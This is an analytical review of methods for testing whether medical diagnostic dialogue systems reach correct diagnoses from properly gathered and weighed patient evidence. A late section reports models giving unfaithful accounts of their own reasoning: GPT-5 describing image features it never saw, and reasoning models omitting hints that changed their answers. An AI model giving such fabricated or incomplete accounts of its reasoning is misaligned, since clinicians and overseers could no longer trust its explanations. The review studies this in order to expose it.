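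Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training without the diagnosis reward. Coverage on the consultation cases rose from 44.7 to 50.1, but diagnosis F1 fell from 39.8 to 35.3. A developer who rewards coverage alone might therefore get a system that covers more but takes less useful histories. However, diagnosis F1 also fell, to 36.3, when they rewarded diagnosis without coverage, so the drop in F1 could equally be due to the other rewards or to the training cases all coming from hospitals.

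The diagnosis reward came from a later version of DeepSeek, so Qwen3-32B may have learned partly to elicit information that DeepSeek models treat as strong evidence. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, the gain on the hospital cases falls from 11.5 points to about 7.5. Most of the gain remains, which suggests that the histories did improve.

### Asking a judge

A tester can also check directly whether the conversation contained enough evidence for a diagnosis. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated patients built from the records of 437 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Twelve models each played an outpatient doctor, asking one question at a time for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 then graded each consultation and was told, among other things, to label the dialogue "true" if it provided sufficient logical evidence for at least one reference diagnosis, and "false"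 otherwise.

Depending on the model, GPT-5 judged that 298 to 332 dialogues contained sufficient evidence, or 67% to 75% of the 442 hospital admissions in the records. Diagnostic accuracy was lower, at 46% to 62%. GPT-4o, for example, had sufficient evidence in 72% of its dialogues but a correct diagnosis in only 46%, so in at least a quarter of its dialogues it had sufficient evidence and still got the diagnosis wrong.

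It is less clear how often the opposite happens and a correct diagnosis lacks support from the patient's answers. Claude 4.6 Sonnet was right in 62% of cases and had insufficient dialogues in 28%, so anywhere from none to all of those dialogues could have ended in a correct diagnosis. Niu and colleagues had labels for correctness and sufficiency for each dialogue but do not report how many insufficient dialogues ended in a correct diagnosis.

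They looked instead at the 190 cases in which all 12 models had sufficient dialogues. On a five-point scale for diagnostic accuracy and reasoning, the models scored 0.15 to 0.28 points higher on these cases than on the whole set. The whole set includes these 190 cases, so the gap between them and the other 252 is larger, at roughly 0.26 to 0.49 points. For comparison, GPT-5 deducted 1.5 points for a completely wrong diagnosis.

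Niu and colleagues infer that the models' diagnostic weakness comes partly from not collecting enough information. That is plausible, but patients from whom all 12 models got enough evidence are probably easier to diagnose. A better comparison would be between models that got enough evidence from a patient and models that did not get enough from the same patient. Scores for the choice of medication changed by only −0.02 to 0.08.

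GPT-5 knew the reference diagnosis when it assigned the label, and hindsight can make thin evidence look sufficient. Anyone who knows that a patient has giant cell arteritis may find a three-week headache quite suggestive. In the example that Niu and colleagues print, a 71-year-old man with known heart failure has chest pain and trouble breathing. GPT-5 noted that this "suggests possible respiratory failure", and apparently counted the dialogue as sufficient for that reason. In the same report, it criticised the system for hardly exploring pneumonia or a blood clot in the lungs. If those explanations were still open, the history supported respiratory failure only weakly.

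Twenty medical experts checked GPT-5's grading on 120 consultations and mostly agreed with it. For diagnosis, the median rating of its assessments was between 4.34 and 4.63 out of 5, depending on which model played the doctor. But the experts saw GPT-5's assessments before giving their ratings, and they rated each diagnostic assessment as a whole. A more informative test would have doctors read the transcripts and say what they would diagnose and how sure they were before seeing the reference diagnosis.

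*MedConsultBench* has a judge score the system's written rationale instead of the dialogue. The judge gives scores from 0 to 1 on four points: whether the rationale covers the key positive findings, uses negative findings to rule out other diseases, gives plausible causes and timing, and is suitably confident. The score for positive findings is 0 if the rationale misses several of them or "relies on unstated evidence".

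That last rule seems designed for dialogue C. Suppose the system there justified its diagnosis by citing jaw pain and a tender scalp, which the patient had never mentioned. Under the rule, it should score zero. But the judge receives a summary of the case, the reference diagnosis and the key findings, not the transcript. If the patient in the stored case does have jaw pain and a tender scalp, the invented evidence would look like excellent coverage, and the judge would need to see what the patient had said to catch it.

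The penalty is also mild. The final score is the average of the four points, so a rationale that relies entirely on unstated evidence can still get 0.75 if it is otherwise perfect. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.75 on this measure, Gemini 3 Pro 0.79 and Qwen3-32B 0.65. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with clinicians' scores (weighted kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.81 between two clinicians), but the judge and the clinicians may have been reading the same summaries. A poor explanation also does not show that the history was poor.

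*MedConsultBench* also tries to fix the moment at which the evidence becomes sufficient. For each disease, clinicians helped to define a minimum set of information, the same kind of list that would make too strict a veto. The history counts as sufficient from the turn when it contains the whole set, and the system's delay is the number of turns it then takes to name the disease:

delay = max(0, turn when the system names the disease − turn when the evidence is sufficient)

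A system that names giant cell arteritis at turn 8, when the evidence was sufficient at turn 5, has a delay of 3. One that names it at turn 2 has a recorded delay of 0, the best possible score. Without the max, its delay would be −3, indicating that the diagnosis came before there was sufficient evidence. Testers could measure premature closure with the same data by keeping the negative numbers.

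### What each diagnosis requires

Cao and Chen (2026) argue in *VeriDx* that proposing a disease creates obligations for the system. If it suggests pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, it has to look for the clot on a scan, assess the patient's risk and consider other reasons for the breathlessness. They consider a diagnosis responsible only if the system has met such obligations, whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

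The test used 188 complicated respiratory cases from real patients. Each case is a record revealed in stages, so nobody questions a patient. The model reads the initial presentation, lists possible diseases and orders tests. It receives results only for the tests it ordered, then revises its list and orders more. After a last batch of evidence, it gives a final diagnosis, the basis for it and a treatment plan. Choosing a test here is much like choosing a question in a dialogue.

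The obligations come from disease profiles, which a language model extracted from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents and physicians reviewed. A profile sets out the typical picture of the disease, findings for and against it, diseases that resemble it, information that is often missing, essential tests, and the conditions for closing the case. After each of the first two stages, VeriDx does the following:

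1. It picks out the diseases the model has proposed and finds the profile for each, allowing for synonyms and spelling.
2. It compares the profile with the evidence so far and the tests the model has ordered.
3. It labels each obligation satisfied, unresolved or violated.
4. It makes small corrections. It can add a disease or a test, but it can remove a disease only if there is explicit evidence against it.

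If the record doesn't mention a finding, VeriDx leaves the obligation unresolved rather than treating the finding as absent. The simulated patient in MDDial, by contrast, denies having any symptom that its case doesn't list.

The three labels distinguish between dialogues that coverage scores don't. VeriDx has no profile for giant cell arteritis, but suppose one required at least one typical symptom besides the headache. Dialogue A would satisfy this obligation. Dialogue C would leave it unresolved, because the system never asked about such a symptom. The variant in which the patient denies all three symptoms would violate it, or come close, since each symptom is absent in many people with the disease. A further obligation to confirm the disease by imaging or biopsy would remain unresolved in all three dialogues. The system in dialogue A could then reasonably send the patient for urgent tests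 without treating the diagnosis as final.

Cao and Chen removed parts of VeriDx one at a time to see which mattered. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1. These are the scores for GPT-5.5 on four of the six aspects:

| Version | Revising the list of diseases | Planning tests | Final diagnosis | Evidence given for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
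| Full VeriDx | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Without disease profiles | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Without the check on the typical picture | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Without the check on similar diseases | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Without the check on closing the case | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Full VeriDx, profiles by specialists | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Removing the profiles eliminated almost all of the benefit, so a general instruction to check one's work would probably not have helped much. Profiles written by specialists did only slightly better than the extracted ones. The check on closing the case also made a large difference. Without it, the model planned fewer of the tests it needed, as one would expect from premature closure.

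Some of the improvement in planning tests is to be expected, because VeriDx adds the tests that guidelines require and the judge gives credit for them. But the added tests also give the model results it would not otherwise have seen, so the better final diagnoses may reflect better supporting evidence. The score for the evidence behind the diagnosis rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84, though it had less room to improve.

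Another of the paper's tables is meant to show how much a model's results improve when specialists' lists and test plans replace its own. It doesn't score obligations. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, has an accuracy of 0.56 in this table, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.5, but these figures are poor evidence that the older model is the better diagnostician. Cao and Chen do not define "accuracy" here, and GPT-5.5 had slightly higher recall (0.64 against 0.62). It may have lost accuracy by adding too many other items, a fault that Cao and Chen observed in many models.

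When specialists supplied the first list and test plan, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose only to 0.36. It reached 0.88 when they also supplied the second list and plan. The specialists' second list probably names the right disease in most cases, so the model may only have had to pick it out. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that models fail because their earlier steps are bad.

Cao and Chen conclude that many diagnostic errors are "broken commitments made earlier in the reasoning process". They do not report how many obligations the models broke, how often doctors would agree with the labels, or how many correct diagnoses left an essential obligation unresolved. The last figure would be the most direct measure of unsupported correct diagnoses, and VeriDx already produces the labels needed to calculate it. Extending the method to dialogues would mainly require profiles that list the symptoms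 to ask about, and profiles for diseases outside the lungs.

### When the patient's reports are wrong

The simulated patients discussed so far give true reports because they answer from a stored record. *Listening to Patients* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that most medical dialogue systems assume an ideal patient, while real patients often misreport their symptoms because they misunderstand them or are upset.

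In one example, a patient who is having a heart attack describes the chest pain as abdominal pain and also reports feeling dizzy. The system accepts this description and suggests stomach flu, whereas an experienced doctor would ask exactly where the pain is. The patient's answers give some support to stomach flu, and the system did use them, but its suggestion was wrong because the patient had misreported where the pain was.

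In an earlier version of the paper, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated that 16.9% of the dialogues in MedDG, a public collection of Chinese medical consultations, contain a misreport. They also cite research that found misreports in 15% to 20% of cases. The MedDG figure is necessarily rough, because a transcript does not record what the patient really felt. A reader can notice when a patient denies ever having had stomach trouble and later mentions occasional stomach pain, but a mistake that the patient never contradicts is much harder to spot.

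To detect misreports automatically, Qin and colleagues draw a graph of the medical terms in the conversation and link those that tend to occur together in other consultations. If *d* is the number of links a term has and *V* is the sum of *d* over all terms, the entropy of a connected graph is

*H* = −Σ (*d*/*V*) log₂(*d*/*V*)

For a graph in several pieces, *H* is a weighted average over the pieces, and a term without links contributes nothing. Suppose headache is linked to jaw pain and to scalp tenderness. The three terms have 2, 1 and 1 links, so *V* is 4 and *H* is 1.5. If the patient then reports a visual disturbance, which is also linked to headache, *H* rises to 1.79. If the patient instead reports ankle pain, which has no links, *H* stays at 1.5, and the system treats the ankle pain as a possible misreport. If the patient takes back the headache, jaw pain and scalp tenderness lose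 their only links and *H* falls to 0. The system treats such a fall as a sign that the patient has denied something important or contradicted an earlier answer.

The system then asks a clarifying question. For an isolated symptom, it looks for a term that would connect that symptom to the others. It asks about a symptom again after a suspicious denial, and asks about details such as duration or location after a contradiction.

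The method detects unusual combinations of symptoms, but these are not always false. People can have a headache and a sore ankle at the same time, and a correct "no" can break a link as easily as a mistaken one. A false report that fits the patient's other answers is more dangerous. Dizziness and abdominal pain may well occur together in many consultations about stomach trouble. If so, the heart patient's mistake would add a link and raise *H*, which the method treats as a sign that the conversation is going well.

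The reported gains are small. Qin and colleagues rated replies on five criteria and added up the ratings. Their system scored 20.33 on MedDG and 20.58 on a second collection, KaMed, compared with 19.93 and 20.16 for GPT-4. It also did slightly better than a version of GPT-4 given the medical terms from the real doctor's reply. Ratings of replies don't show how many wrong diagnoses a clarifying question would prevent.

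Other systems rarely check even the answers that patients say they are unsure about. In AIPatient Arena, Niu and colleagues found that the models failed to follow up a "don't know" or "not sure" within three turns in 90% to 99% of consultations, depending on the model. Some of those answers may only have reflected gaps in the hospital record, which further questions could not have filled. But a real patient who is unsure where it hurts can usually say more when asked.

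A shared reader would not have helped the heart patient, since it would receive the words "abdominal pain" and might well reach the same diagnosis. A judge who knew the reference diagnosis would see that the history did not support a heart attack, but might blame the patient's answers rather than the system's failure to ask the necessary question. A list of obligations has the best chance of exposing the error. Some heart attacks cause pain in the upper abdomen, so a profile for stomach flu could require the system to rule out a heart attack before closing the case, even if the patient never mentions the chest.

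## Whether the system used the symptoms the patient reported

A patient's answers can justify a diagnosis that the system would have given whatever the patient said, like that of the imagined system that diagnoses giant cell arteritis for every headache lasting more than two weeks. To detect this, a tester changes the patient's answer about one symptom, keeps the rest of the history the same, and runs the system again. If the diagnosis or the probability the system assigns to it changes in the direction the medical evidence warrants, the diagnosis depends on that answer.

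### How much one answer should matter

Bayes' rule gives a standard for the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the disease before the patient answers a question, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Each question has one likelihood ratio for a yes and another for a no. *Diagnostic Challenges and Modern Therapeutic Strategies in Giant Cell Arteritis* attributes jaw pain on chewing to a poor blood supply to the chewing muscles. For this symptom, van der Geest and colleagues found likelihood ratios of 4.90 for a yes and 0.68 for a no. Among patients whom doctors already suspect of having the disease, a yes raises the chance of it from 30.5% to 68%, as in dialogue A. A no lowers the chance to 23%, because the odds fall from 0.439 to 0.439 × 0.68 = 0.298.

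A system that gives the same probability of disease whether the patient answers yes or no about jaw pain is not using the answer. If it lowers the probability as much after a no as it raises it after a yes, it is using the answer badly. A yes should add about 38 percentage points and a no should subtract fewer than 8, because most people with the disease have no jaw pain, so its absence is weak evidence.

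The tester doesn't need to know the prior odds, because dividing the odds after a yes by the odds after a no cancels them out. For jaw pain the ratio should be 4.90/0.68, or about 7.2, while a ratio of 1 would mean that the answer made no difference. Suppose a system puts the chance of giant cell arteritis at 80% after a yes and 60% after a no. Its odds are 4 and 1.5, and their ratio is 2.7, so it uses the answer but gives it too little weight.

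The same calculation for other symptoms shows how much the right reaction varies:

| Symptom | Chance after yes | Chance after no | Odds after yes ÷ odds after no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw pain on chewing | 68% | 23% | 7.2 |
| Scalp tenderness | 45% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Headache | 37% | 21% | 2.2 |
| Visual disturbance | 34% | 29% | 1.3 |
| Muscle aches | 29% | 32% | 0.9 |

Disturbed vision is alarming because of what it may lead to, but it hardly helps identify who has the disease. A system that became much more confident in the diagnosis after a patient reported disturbed vision would be giving that symptom too much weight.

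These figures are too uncertain to set a strict pass mark. The 95% confidence interval for the jaw pain ratio runs from 5.45 to 9.62. *Temporal Artery Biopsy* reports a more recent series, in which 60.5% of patients with a positive biopsy and 14.6% of those with a negative one had jaw pain, an odds ratio of 9.0. The ratio may also be smaller once the patient has confirmed other symptoms that tend to accompany jaw pain. It is therefore easier to test whether the probability moves in the right direction than whether it moves by the right amount.

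A tester who checks only the first diagnosis on the list can miss a correct response to a symptom. In the earlier example, two of 100 patients with a headache had giant cell arteritis. A yes raises the chance of the disease from 2% to 9%, and a no lowers it to 1.4%. Tension-type headache should stay at the top of the list in both cases, but a careful system would order urgent tests only after a yes. A tester can see how the answer changes the probabilities in a system such as APP, which keeps one for each disease. If a system only names a disease, the tester can run it many times and count how often each disease comes up, but the counts reflect the system's variability as well as its confidence.

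Patients often misreport their symptoms, as Qin and colleagues stress, so a system sometimes has good reason to doubt an answer. But van der Geest and colleagues' ratios come from histories that doctors took from real patients, so they already reflect a normal amount of misreporting. To give a yes much less weight than the ratios imply, a system would need a specific reason, such as the patient having just said that eating is painless.

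### Four ways to alter a history

A tester can change one of the patient's answers in the finished transcript and ask the system for a new diagnosis. This isolates the effect of that answer, because every other line stays the same. The tester can also change the stored case and run a new conversation. That is closer to real use, but the system may then ask different questions, which could themselves change the diagnosis. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so either method needs several runs of both the original and the changed version.

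There are four obvious changes to try:

| Change to dialogue A | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the exchange about jaw pain | Whether the diagnosis needed that answer | Another symptom may be enough without it |
| Turn the yes into a no | Whether the system tells presence from absence | The new history may contradict itself |
| Add muscle aches | Whether the diagnosis stays put when it should | A system that ignores every answer passes |
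| Keep only the self-report | What all the answers contributed together | It does not show which answer mattered |

Deleting an exchange and reversing the patient's answer should have different effects. Deleting the exchange leaves jaw pain unmentioned, so the chance of disease should fall from 68% back to 30.5%. Reversing the answer, so that the patient denies jaw pain, should lower it to 23%. A system that gives 23% after both changes is treating a symptom that never came up as one the patient denied.

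Reversal can also expose a system that reacts to the mention of a symptom, whether or not the patient reports having it. If "jaw pain" in the transcript raises such a system's probability for giant cell arteritis, "no jaw pain" may raise it too. Deletion would not reveal this fault because it removes the words along with the symptom, so the system would appear to use the answer correctly. However, a tester who reverses an answer also has to check for later remarks that depend on it. If the patient denies jaw pain at turn 3 but says at turn 6 that it is worse at meals, the system has no clear answer to use.

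If removing a symptom changes the system's diagnosis, the new diagnosis also matters. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) describes a test that deletes one clause at a time from a patient's account. It records how far the probability of the correct disease falls, whether another disease becomes the most probable, and which disease gains probability. If jaw pain is deleted from a history of headache, the probability should shift to migraine or tension-type headache, not to a kidney infection. Deleting a secondary symptom should barely change the probabilities.

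An added symptom should be one that research has shown to be uninformative. Muscle aches hardly affected the odds of giant cell arteritis in van der Geest and colleagues' data, though they may look relevant because polymyalgia rheumatica often accompanies the disease. A previous diagnosis of polymyalgia rheumatica roughly doubled the odds, so adding one would test something different. A tester can also reword the history without changing any facts. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had a language model retell clinical cases as patients might, and found that diagnostic models became less accurate.

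The baseline used earlier, which keeps only the patient's self-report, measures what questions add on average, but in a single case it can mislead in both directions. If the system still diagnoses giant cell arteritis from the headache alone, it may have guessed, or the patient's answers may have raised its confidence from 35% to 80% without changing its top diagnosis.

Deleting one symptom at a time doesn't show whether a system used the symptoms when two of them are each enough for the diagnosis. For example, a system might diagnose giant cell arteritis if the patient has either jaw pain or a tender scalp. In dialogue A the patient has both. If the tester deletes only one, the other is still enough and the diagnosis doesn't change, so the test can't distinguish this system from the one that diagnoses the disease for every persistent headache. Deleting both symptoms distinguishes the two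 systems, because only the one that uses these symptoms then changes its diagnosis.

Adding symptoms to the bare self-report also distinguishes the two systems. Either jaw pain or a tender scalp alone would change the diagnosis of the system that uses these symptoms. A system that requires both symptoms does the opposite, changing its diagnosis when either one is deleted but not when either one is added alone.

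Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three symptoms can be deleted in seven combinations, but ten can be deleted in 1,023. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) has a language model pick out a group of findings that together support a diagnosis. The model can then remove, negate, weaken or replace the group, but must leave every other word of the case unchanged. This works for the two sufficient symptoms if the model puts both in the group. If it leaves out the tender scalp, the diagnosis will again stay the same, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the system ignored the jaw pain.

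### Asking only when the answer could matter

A system can apply a similar test to its own questions during the conversation. Junfan Lin and colleagues described an early attempt, INS-DS, in 2020. They objected that researchers judged diagnostic dialogue systems by accuracy alone and ignored whether the questioning made medical sense. One of the system's two modules proposes the next question, and the other works out what the diagnosis would be after each possible reply. The system asks the question only if those diagnoses differ. Otherwise, it stops and gives the diagnosis.

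In dialogue A, suppose the system's leading diagnosis is migraine after the patient reports the headache, and it could next ask about jaw pain. The question is worth asking if a yes would change the diagnosis to giant cell arteritis and a no would leave it at migraine. But a system that looks only one question ahead can end the conversation too early. If changing the diagnosis would take both jaw pain and a tender scalp, neither answer alone could change it, so the system would ask about neither.

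A related system, P2A, avoids this by considering all the missing answers at once. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Causality-Aware Inferring*, describe the steps it takes at each turn:

1. It generates many possible complete sets of answers, all of which keep the answers the patient has already given.
2. Several separately trained classifiers diagnose each complete set.
3. For each disease *j*, it calculates the average probability *μ*(*j*) and the standard deviation *σ*(*j*), which measures how much the probability varies.
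4. It stops if the leading disease *i* satisfies *μ*(*i*) > *μ*(*j*) + 3*σ*(*j*) for every other disease *j*. Otherwise it asks another question, up to a maximum number of turns.

Suppose giant cell arteritis averages 70% and migraine, its only serious rival, averages 20%. If migraine has a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold is 20 + 15 = 35%, and the system stops. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the threshold is 20 + 60 = 80%, and the system keeps asking questions, because some plausible answers would still put migraine well ahead. A rule that stopped whenever the leading disease reached 70% would stop in both cases.

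Lin and colleagues also changed the simulated patient used for training. Earlier simulated patients replied "not sure" about any symptom missing from the record, so a system could not learn what a yes or no would imply. Theirs takes the answer from a similar patient with the same disease. That answer may be false for the original patient, but over many cases such answers should teach a system more about which symptoms go with which diseases.

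This approach makes a system less likely to stop while it still has useful questions to ask, but the system's own diagnoses determine which questions count as useful. No possible answer would change the diagnosis of the system with the two-week rule, so by the INS-DS standard it could rightly stop at once, even though its diagnosis depends only on the length of the headache. An outside tester still has to compare the system's reactions with medical evidence.

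A system can also depend too much on an answer. The system in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) keeps the diseases linked to a symptom if the patient reports it and removes them if the patient denies it. This may work for the synthetic patients in its tests, but it would rule out giant cell arteritis in any real patient who denied jaw pain, although 62.5% of people with the disease would give that answer. The reversal test would show that the disease's probability changed in the right direction, but only the likelihood ratios would show that the change was far too large.

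### Experiments that change the evidence

Researchers have altered many written cases to see how language models' answers change. These experiments show different things about whether the models use symptoms, depending on what the researchers altered.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the patient details the same and changed the answer options. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. On those 68 questions, accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 85% to 49% for GPT-4o and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3.

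Bedi and colleagues take such drops as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. The models seem to have relied partly on recognising a familiar answer. But the symptoms were identical in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether the models used them. The new version may also be harder even for a good reasoner, who has to confidently rule out every other option before choosing "none".

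Removing evidence is a more direct test. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions that pair a short case with a medical image, both with and without the image. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% when the image was removed. Many of these questions may be answerable from the text alone, so the researchers selected 175 that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of these correctly with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing would give 20%.

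Part of this success came from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, as expected, since irrelevant options should make the right one easier to identify. The drop without the image suggests that the model had learned which answer tends to go with a particular set of alternatives, or had seen the questions in training. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often declined to answer, as one would want a doctor to do.

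Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a different option, which changed the correct answer but not the text. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. GPT-5 still chose the answer that matched the new image in about half of the cases, so it was using the images, but not reliably.

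*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed the symptoms themselves. It used synthetic patients from DDXPlus for whom the correct disease and its closest rival were almost equally probable. A language model turned each record into a first-person account, then replaced the findings that favoured the correct disease with findings that favoured the rival, leaving the rest of the account unchanged. This produced 5,383 pairs of original and altered accounts, covering 49 diseases. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of those sound.

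A model that uses the deciding symptoms should change its diagnosis to the rival. Chen and colleagues report how often models got both cases right and how often they kept the old diagnosis. Dividing by the share of original cases that each model got right gives the following:

| Model | Original case right | Then switched correctly | Then kept the old diagnosis | Then gave another wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
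| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B with ECR-Agent | 69% | 35% | 34% | 31% |

When GPT-5 diagnosed the original case in a pair correctly, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case half the time, even though the evidence had changed. Some of its correct diagnoses were probably luck, because two diseases fitted the original case about equally well. But repeating the diagnosis was still wrong, because the deciding evidence in the altered case pointed to the other disease. The models repeated the original diagnosis especially often for diseases that resemble more common conditions, such as a new HIV infection, which can look like flu.

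The table does not support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are more prone to this error, at least for GPT-5. They base the conclusion on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keeping the old diagnosis more often than weaker models did. But GPT-5 switched correctly as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. When it failed to switch, it mostly repeated the old diagnosis, while the other two more often named some third disease, which does not mean that they used the evidence better.

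Chen and colleagues' own method, ECR-Agent, has the model label each finding as present, absent or missing, then look for evidence for and against every candidate disease. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the original cases by 29 points but the model's rate of correct switches by only about 5 points, even though ECR-Agent had learned from other DDXPlus cases.

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. Clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children in the patient's or parent's own voice. In the second case of each pair, they changed as few details as they could to make a different diagnosis correct. They might replace a symptom, make it more severe, or change a risk factor or the timing. When GPT-5.4 got the original case right, it failed the altered case 25.6% of the time. The figure was 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50.4% for GLM-5.

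Adewuyi and colleagues attribute these failures to fixation, meaning that a model holds on to the old diagnosis when the evidence changes. But their rate counts any wrong answer to the altered case, whereas the *MedEinst* rate counts only the old diagnosis. A better check is whether a model does worse on the altered case after getting the original right. They report the necessary counts for GPT-4o, which had medical reference texts to consult:

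| Original case | Pairs | Altered case right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 167 | 107 (64%) |
| Wrong | 50 | 32 (64%) |

GPT-4o did equally well on the altered case whether or not it had diagnosed the original correctly. It got 64% of the altered cases right, compared with 77% of the originals, so the altered cases may be harder. Fixation could still account for some failures. A model that understands a topic should tend to get both cases right, which would hide the effect of fixation. But the 25% to 50% failure rates do not measure how often models ignored the changed symptom.

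In all of these experiments, the model received the evidence at the start and did not have to ask for it. According to a summary by OpenTrain AI (2026), MedDialBench uses dialogue, but it varies the simulated patient's behavior in graded steps, not the patient's symptoms. A model may make less use of a patient's answer when that answer is one of many short replies. GPT-4's accuracy rose when Johri and colleagues rewrote its dialogues as summaries, which suggests that it had not made full use of what the patients told it.

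A diagnosis can also get worse during a dialogue. In the kidney case from Seo and colleagues' study, the model changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after the patient truthfully answered a question about how severe the pain was. The model used the answer but gave it far too much weight. The question would still count as useful under the exploration score that Fansi Tchango and colleagues use, because the score measures how much the probabilities change, not whether they change for the better.

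### Why the system's explanation is not enough

Reading the system's stated reasoning would be much easier than altering hundreds of histories. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it often looks like a doctor's. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, examined DeepSeek R1's reasoning on 100 MedQA questions and judged it medically sound for the 93 that the model answered correctly.

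One of the seven errors was unusual because DeepSeek R1's final answer contradicted its written reasoning. The question concerned a baby who was vomiting bile, and the correct answer was option A, a fault in the development of the pancreas. The model settled on this answer in its reasoning but then gave option B, a blockage of the duodenum (the first part of the small intestine).

Moëll and colleagues saw the reasoning conflict with the answer in only one of 100 questions. They argue that doctors should see both so that they can notice such a conflict. That is sensible, but doctors would find it much harder to notice reasoning that agrees with the answer without describing how the system produced it.

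When Gu and colleagues withheld the images from GPT-5, it sometimes chose the right answer and then, when asked to explain, described features of an image it had never received. The explanation fitted the diagnosis, and a reader who did not know the image was missing would have had no reason to doubt it. In a dialogue, a reader could at least check the explanation against the transcript for invented symptoms.

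When a symptom appears in the transcript, it is harder to tell whether the model used it, because a model can mention a symptom without giving it any weight. Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors on altered cases and found that the model completely ignored the deciding symptoms in just over 35% of them. In most of the others, it acknowledged those symptoms but still gave the wrong diagnosis, either because it analysed them too little or because it explained them away. A tester who only counted the symptoms mentioned in the explanation would have credited the model with using them.

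Written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Neither model is recent and the questions were not diagnostic conversations, so the rates may be quite different for a medical dialogue system. The researchers could identify the omissions only because they had changed the input and seen the answer change.

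The same is true of a medical explanation. Suppose the system with the two-week rule is told that the patient has jaw pain, and writes that jaw pain suggests giant cell arteritis. The tester then changes the patient's answer to say there is no jaw pain. The system makes the same diagnosis with the same probability, but now writes that the absence of jaw pain does not rule the disease out. Both explanations are medically correct, and a doctor who read only one transcript would find nothing wrong. The tester has to compare the two diagnoses to see that the system did not use the patient's answer.

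## How often correct diagnoses rest on poor reasoning

To say how often correct diagnoses rest on poor reasoning, someone has to examine the correct ones and look for faults:

faulty share = (correct diagnoses with faulty reasoning) / (all correct diagnoses)

Few studies count how often a correct diagnosis rests on poor reasoning. Most look for faults only in wrong diagnoses, or average the quality of reasoning across right and wrong ones. The direct counts come from exam questions and medical images, where between none and about a third of correct answers rested on poor reasoning. The evidence for dialogues is only indirect.

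### Evidence from dialogues

The closest thing to a count is in *MedRoundsQA*, for which clinicians audited 100 conversations that ended in a correct diagnosis and 100 that ended in a wrong one. However, they recorded good habits in the successful conversations and faults in the failed ones:

| Diagnosis | What the clinicians recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Went in order from history to examination to tests | 61% |
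| Correct | Compared plausible diagnoses, with evidence for and against | 48% |
| Wrong | Repetitive or empty turns | 57% |
| Wrong | Held on to an early idea despite contrary evidence | 49% |
| Wrong | Missed psychological or social cues, or kept looking for a physical cause | 36% |

The audit therefore doesn't show how many correct diagnoses followed repetitive questions or a fixation on one idea. By subtraction, 52 of the 100 successful conversations contained no explicit comparison of diagnoses. These 52 weren't necessarily all faulty, because a system can weigh alternatives without writing them down, and some cases don't need a comparison. The easy cases in *MedRoundsQA*, for example, often depended on a single telling clue. The separate lists also suggest that the clinicians knew which conversations had succeeded, which may have led them to judge the successful ones more generously.

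A short interview is not a fault in itself. Three resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. They diagnosed 48% of cases correctly after an average of about 7 turns, while five models diagnosed 27% correctly after about 12.

Correct diagnoses in this test are also hard to interpret because the system receives a short chart of examination findings and test results before it asks anything. For one patient with emphysema, the stored record includes wheezing and a chest X-ray showing overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm. A system could make a well-supported diagnosis of emphysema from these findings without using anything the patient said. The chart might also help explain how Kimi-K2.5 could be the most accurate model while asking about so little.

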